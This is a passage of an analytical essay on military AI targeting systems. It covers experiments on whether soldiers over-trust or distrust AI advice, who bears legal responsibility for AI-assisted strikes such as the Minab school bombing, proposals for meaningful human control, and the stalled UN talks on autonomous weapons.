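Legal scholars who write about these systems have relied on the idea of automation bias more than Goodfriend has. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, complains that they assume this bias without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. He tested the question with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at Haifa, in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026.

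The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read about possible strikes and decided whether to approve them. Some received intelligence from the AI system, and others received it from human analysts. The project description, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had suggested that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

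Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, and the difference was clearest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detail about the intelligence eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

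The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the study in a blog post, *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). A commenter there who had read the paper added that participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. If that is right, the decision depended partly on who the reviewer was, regardless of the source of the intelligence.

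This is the best direct evidence so far on the question, because the participants came from the military whose conduct is in dispute and used a replica of a real system. It counts against the idea that soldiers naturally obey a targeting algorithm. It is also some evidence against Goodfriend's claim about moral erosion, since participants were most wary of the machine when many civilians would die.

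But the study compares trust in software with trust in people, and officers can trust both too much. Suppose they approved 95 percent of strikes recommended by a human analyst and 85 percent of those recommended by software. A researcher would correctly report algorithm aversion, although the officers had rejected only about one in seven of the software's recommendations. Judging whether review works also requires knowing how often people reject wrong targets.

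The reported effect of explanations also calls for caution. The researchers say that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which would be welcome. But if an explanation makes an officer more willing to approve a recommendation, it does harm whenever that recommendation is mistaken.

### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues did test whether people follow wrong advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and recruited 236. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn conducted in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024.

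Each participant looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

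In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake, which would understate the problem. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Automation bias therefore occurred even among people with military training, but it was far from universal.

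They also classified 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials as algorithm aversion, meaning that a cadet did not follow correct advice. This figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 516 trials, which is about how many there would be if it included every easier round with AI advice. Many cadets may therefore have already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

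Their most useful result for Gaza, which has received less attention, is that cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. This looks like good judgement, and Kahn and colleagues treat it as such, but the cadets were relying on an official description of reliability. If a commander wrongly tells well-trained officers that a system is good enough to use, they may trust it for that reason, and the mistake then affects every target they review.

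The comparison with the public can't show that military education caused the lower rate, because the two surveys were three years apart, during which many people started using AI, and cadets differ from other students in more than their training. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier work did find that knowledge matters. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards aversion, people with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

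Other military studies also give little support to the idea that soldiers trust machines blindly. An experiment discussed by Brookings found that American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The experiment measured attitudes, which may not predict what troops do on duty. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse. They suggest that the participants were confident in what they could perceive directly.

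The cadets could look at the aircraft's wings, but an analyst reviewing a Lavender target often had no such independent view. The analyst had a name and a score, and had to search for anything that might contradict them. People who override a machine when they can see the evidence for themselves may behave differently when nearly all their information comes from the machine.

People can also cause deaths by overriding a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

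### How far do the experiments answer Goodfriend?

*Black Box Warfare* addresses a claim that Goodfriend mostly doesn't make. If officers in Gaza approved bad targets because commanders wanted a large number of targets, an experiment without a commander can't reproduce the cause. Participants had no quota to fill, no superior waiting for the next name, and hadn't spent weeks on shifts after a massacre in their own country. They also knew that researchers were studying them, and a reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether this made them more careful. Publicity about Lavender may also have made Israeli personnel warier of such systems than they were in October 2023.

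Kahn and colleagues recognise the distinction. They write that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior commanders, not biased operators. They propose testing this with teams in a laboratory. Until someone does, the experiments and Goodfriend's interviews are compatible, because soldiers may be sceptical of software when left to themselves and still approve its recommendations when told to.

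The experiments weaken one reading of her work, that AI's apparent precision persuades officers to kill. The Israeli participants were less willing to approve a strike when a machine recommended it. If AI makes violence look more rational, as Goodfriend argues, it may do so mainly to politicians and the public, whom the experiments did not test.

Deciding carefully on each strike also does not give a person control over the campaign. Shereshevsky worries more about scale than about automation bias. He imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and a system that finds 50 in a day. An officer could review each of those 50 properly and reject the bad ones, but would not control how many arrived the next morning or how many civilian deaths the rules allowed for each.

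## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted strike, and do the rules cover it?

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He imagined a machine that chose its own targets in ways that neither its programmers nor its users could predict. The programmers may have warned the army about this, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less its choices follow from their code. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose its victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought it wrong to use such weapons because he believed a just war requires someone to be responsible for them. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused with a machine's help for which nobody can fairly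 be held responsible.

Many readers will still want to blame the commander. An officer who deploys a weapon without knowing whom it will attack risks other people's lives, and criminal law often punishes recklessness. Sparrow replies that the more independent the machine is, the less fair it is to blame the officer for what it does.

The systems in Goodfriend's April 2024 article for +972 Magazine leave much less room for this problem. Israeli officers reportedly chose Lavender's threshold, set the limit on civilian deaths and approved each strike. Goodfriend herself writes that a "concerted chain of command" determines how the army uses these tools, with "severe implications for Israeli military officials". She attributes the broader claim that the killing results from human decisions to the experts she interviewed. One of them, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, called the technology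 problematic but said that how the army uses it also matters, "and those are human decisions".

### Are the technology companies liable?

Goodfriend also writes that technology companies "may be legally implicated" in Israel's violations, because private firms extract and analyse much of the data behind the targeting systems. Her main example is a Google photo database that, according to the New York Times, the army used to identify people in Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who campaigned against the company's work for the army, told her that this use violated Google's policies and that the tools "are trained on family photographs". Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, made the article's strongest legal claim, that the companies risk "being held guilty of aiding and abetting" a serious crime.

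It would be hard to prove that a technology company was complicit in war crimes because an army used its products. The army breached Google's policies, but breaking terms of use isn't a war crime. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and under its statute a person who assists a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it. An executive who sold cloud storage for profit can usually deny having that purpose. Some national courts apply looser tests, and the case would be stronger against a firm that adapted its product for targeting or kept supplying it after learning how the army used it. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should take extra care in conflicts, but the principles are not binding.

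### Can control concentrate while blame disperses?

Goodfriend argued at the Boston Review panel that automation concentrates discretion among fewer people. This seems to conflict with her articles, which describe many people who each did a small part of the work, from reservists searching databases to engineers in California.

Both can be true, because controlling the rules is different from being involved in a particular death. A few generals could lower Lavender's threshold and affect thousands of strikes without having to choose the family in a given house. The analyst who approved that strike can say the army had authorised the list. The engineer can say the software only made recommendations, and the general can say officers reviewed every case. Each excuse is partly true, even though the general had far more power than the analyst.

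It is fair to blame a commander who sets a low threshold for a system the army knows makes mistakes, so this is not the gap Sparrow described. The difficulty is finding a court or inquiry that will blame the commander.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, lowered from 168. It includes 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school. The figures of 165 to 175 common in articles from the spring are out of date.

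The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers came down and a sports field appeared, all visible from space. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly produced coordinates from that listing without checking it against current images.

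Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the mistake. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

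Nobody outside the investigation knows whether AI played any part. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) was citing media reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that it planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It still had not released them more than three weeks after the vote.

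Maven helped American forces choose targets that day, but this doesn't show that it selected the school. Just Security suggests that software may have copied the old label into the strike plan and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". But if CNN's sources are right, people disregarded a valid warning in at least one piece of software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Responsibility for checking the building was certainly spread among several people. The intelligence agency kept the database, but Just Security argues that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander all shared the duty to verify the target. Responsibility can be spread this way without AI, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. There is less evidence that control was concentrated. The public doesn't know who decided to ignore the warnings, or whether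 a senior commander told staff to put speed first.

### Crootof's case against the Pentagon

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the main problem was a badly flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had been trying to fix the targeting process. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs.

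It is harder to show that the old policies would have saved the school, because the reformed system never had to handle an air campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day. Still, a planner in a hurry is unlikely to ask whether a building next to a base has changed use, so it made sense to employ people whose job was to prevent such mistakes.

Crootof also argues that a human in the loop is no solution. She cites the USS Vincennes, writing that its combat system labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues write instead that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. The case is poor evidence for either side unless someone reconciles the two accounts.

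Her legal argument is stronger. War crimes require wilful conduct, and a state is responsible only if it has committed a wrongful act, so an accident can leave the victims with no remedy. Just Security largely agrees about individuals. The closest offence under the International Criminal Court's statute is intentionally attacking civilian objects, and relying on an old database is far from intentional. The United States isn't a party to the statute anyway. A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

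But that law applies only to people in uniform. A court-martial could convict an officer who failed to check the database, but it could not try a civilian defence secretary for closing the offices meant to prevent such failures. In this case the person with more control would face less legal risk. Military contractors are also shielded from product liability, Crootof notes, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defective products.

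The reported warnings are stronger evidence of negligence than of a war crime. A commander can be criminally liable for consciously disregarding information that clearly indicates a violation. A commander warned only that a file is old would not know that the building is now a school. The planners might have learned that from the 2019 note, but apparently none of them saw it.

The loophole may be narrower for the state. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement from that March, treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that reading, the United States broke the law even if everyone involved made an honest mistake. The families would still have no guarantee of payment. Crootof therefore proposes new ways to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, which would also give militaries a reason to prevent such accidents. Because the Pentagon's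 budget is so large, publicly acknowledging its mistakes might give it a stronger reason than the cost of the payments.

### Applying the laws of war to fast target lists

Under the rule of distinction, whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it is when the missile arrives, not on what it was when an analyst added it to a list. A target prepared years in advance can therefore become unlawful before it is attacked. Suppose ten targets on a list of 1,000 are out of date. An air force that attacks the whole list on the first day will hit all ten. If it attacks 100 targets a day, it will hit about one of them on the first day, and staff will have time to look for the other nine.

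A mistake about distinction also distorts the proportionality assessment. A planner who believes a building is an unoccupied military facility expects few or no civilian deaths, so the attack looks proportionate. The proportionality rule also applies to each attack separately, so nobody has to add up the expected deaths from 1,000 strikes and ask whether the total is excessive.

The rule on precautions is the most relevant one at Minab. How much checking is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army which chooses a fast, AI-enabled method cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument is most persuasive for fixed targets. A commander who wants surprise may have good reason to hit hundreds of buildings at once, but can check them before the war starts. If a mobile launcher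 is about to fire, the enemy has imposed the deadline, and people may die if the commander waits.

Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. According to Airwars, a teacher who survived said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. That would have left almost no time to notice the mistake and stop the attack, so any failure to take precautions probably happened earlier, when planners assigned several missiles to the site.

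### Lawful attacks without restraint

Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University and Shereshevsky think that targeting software could make war more destructive even if an army checked every target properly. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them. Armies have usually left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lacked the staff to find them. Software removes much of the staffing limit. In Shereshevsky's example, software raises the number of lawful targets an army finds from 100 a year to 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year, and the army could attack them all without breaking the law.

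Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not an empirical finding, and he leaves open whether armies without the software would cause much less destruction. The Iran war gives some reason to doubt the larger number. Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that his list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by O'Connor. Software can find targets faster, but an enemy has a limited number of missile batteries and command posts. To keep producing 50 targets a day, an army may have to attack less important people and places, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it lowered its standards for Lavender.

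Shany and Shereshevsky suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes planned with decision support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or it could allow such harm only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that defenders might place more fighters among civilians to gain protection from the rule.

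A threshold for each strike also wouldn't limit the number of strikes. With a limit of one civilian death per strike, an army that attacked 18,000 targets could still kill 18,000 civilians. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would do more to limit the total. Israel already calls Lavender a database, and either rule would give armies a reason to deny that software had helped plan a strike. Outsiders could rarely disprove such a denial.

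### What would meaningful human control require?

Governments' efforts to regulate military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Lavender, Habsora and Maven largely fall outside those talks because a person formally approves each strike, even if that person spends only 20 seconds on it.

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard that would cover such cases. It requires a person to understand a decision to use force and be able to change it, not merely approve it. Human Rights Watch argues that systems must work at a speed and scale their users can mentally handle, and that users need training, information, time and suitable procedures. It also wants the systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, so that investigators can later find out how a target was chosen.

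Under this standard, an analyst reviewing a Lavender target would need to see the messages and phone records behind the score, and be free to reject the target without punishment. The military would also have to limit strikes to the number its available reviewers could check. A check that only confirms the target is a man would clearly fail. The Minab case is less clear, because a careful officer with plenty of time could still have approved the school as a target if every available file listed it as a base.

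Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. His point applies to Gaza, where the Israeli army reportedly stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, it couldn't learn from its mistakes in those strikes, however carefully it reviewed the next target.

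### The UN talks

In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, so states could discuss decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It wants the moratorium to last until states can guarantee meaningful human control and protect people's data rights, among other conditions. It also asked governments to disclose how their militaries already use AI.

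A moratorium would cover the systems Goodfriend writes about, but it could also stop armies from using AI to protect civilians. This would happen if "the basis for targeting decisions" includes tools that only remove targets from a list. Software that compares old and new satellite images, for example, might have revealed the school. An exception for such tools would fix this, though an army might then label a system protective while using it to find targets.

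In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly urged states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and their organizations issued another warning in August 2026. The weapons convention held its review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the level of support halfway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

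Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened the conference's text. Most states had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of 21 November, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status was not settled. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Israel as another opponent of a binding treaty.

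Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations. Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has made a similar argument, adding in a 2018 paper for the same talks that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Løvold, who favours a treaty, treats the opponents mainly as obstructive, but their claim about existing law deserves an answer. At Minab the law already required attackers to verify the target, and a new ban on autonomous weapons would have added nothing if an officer approved the strike. The claim is much weaker as a reply to Shany and Shereshevsky, who are concerned about destruction that existing law allows.
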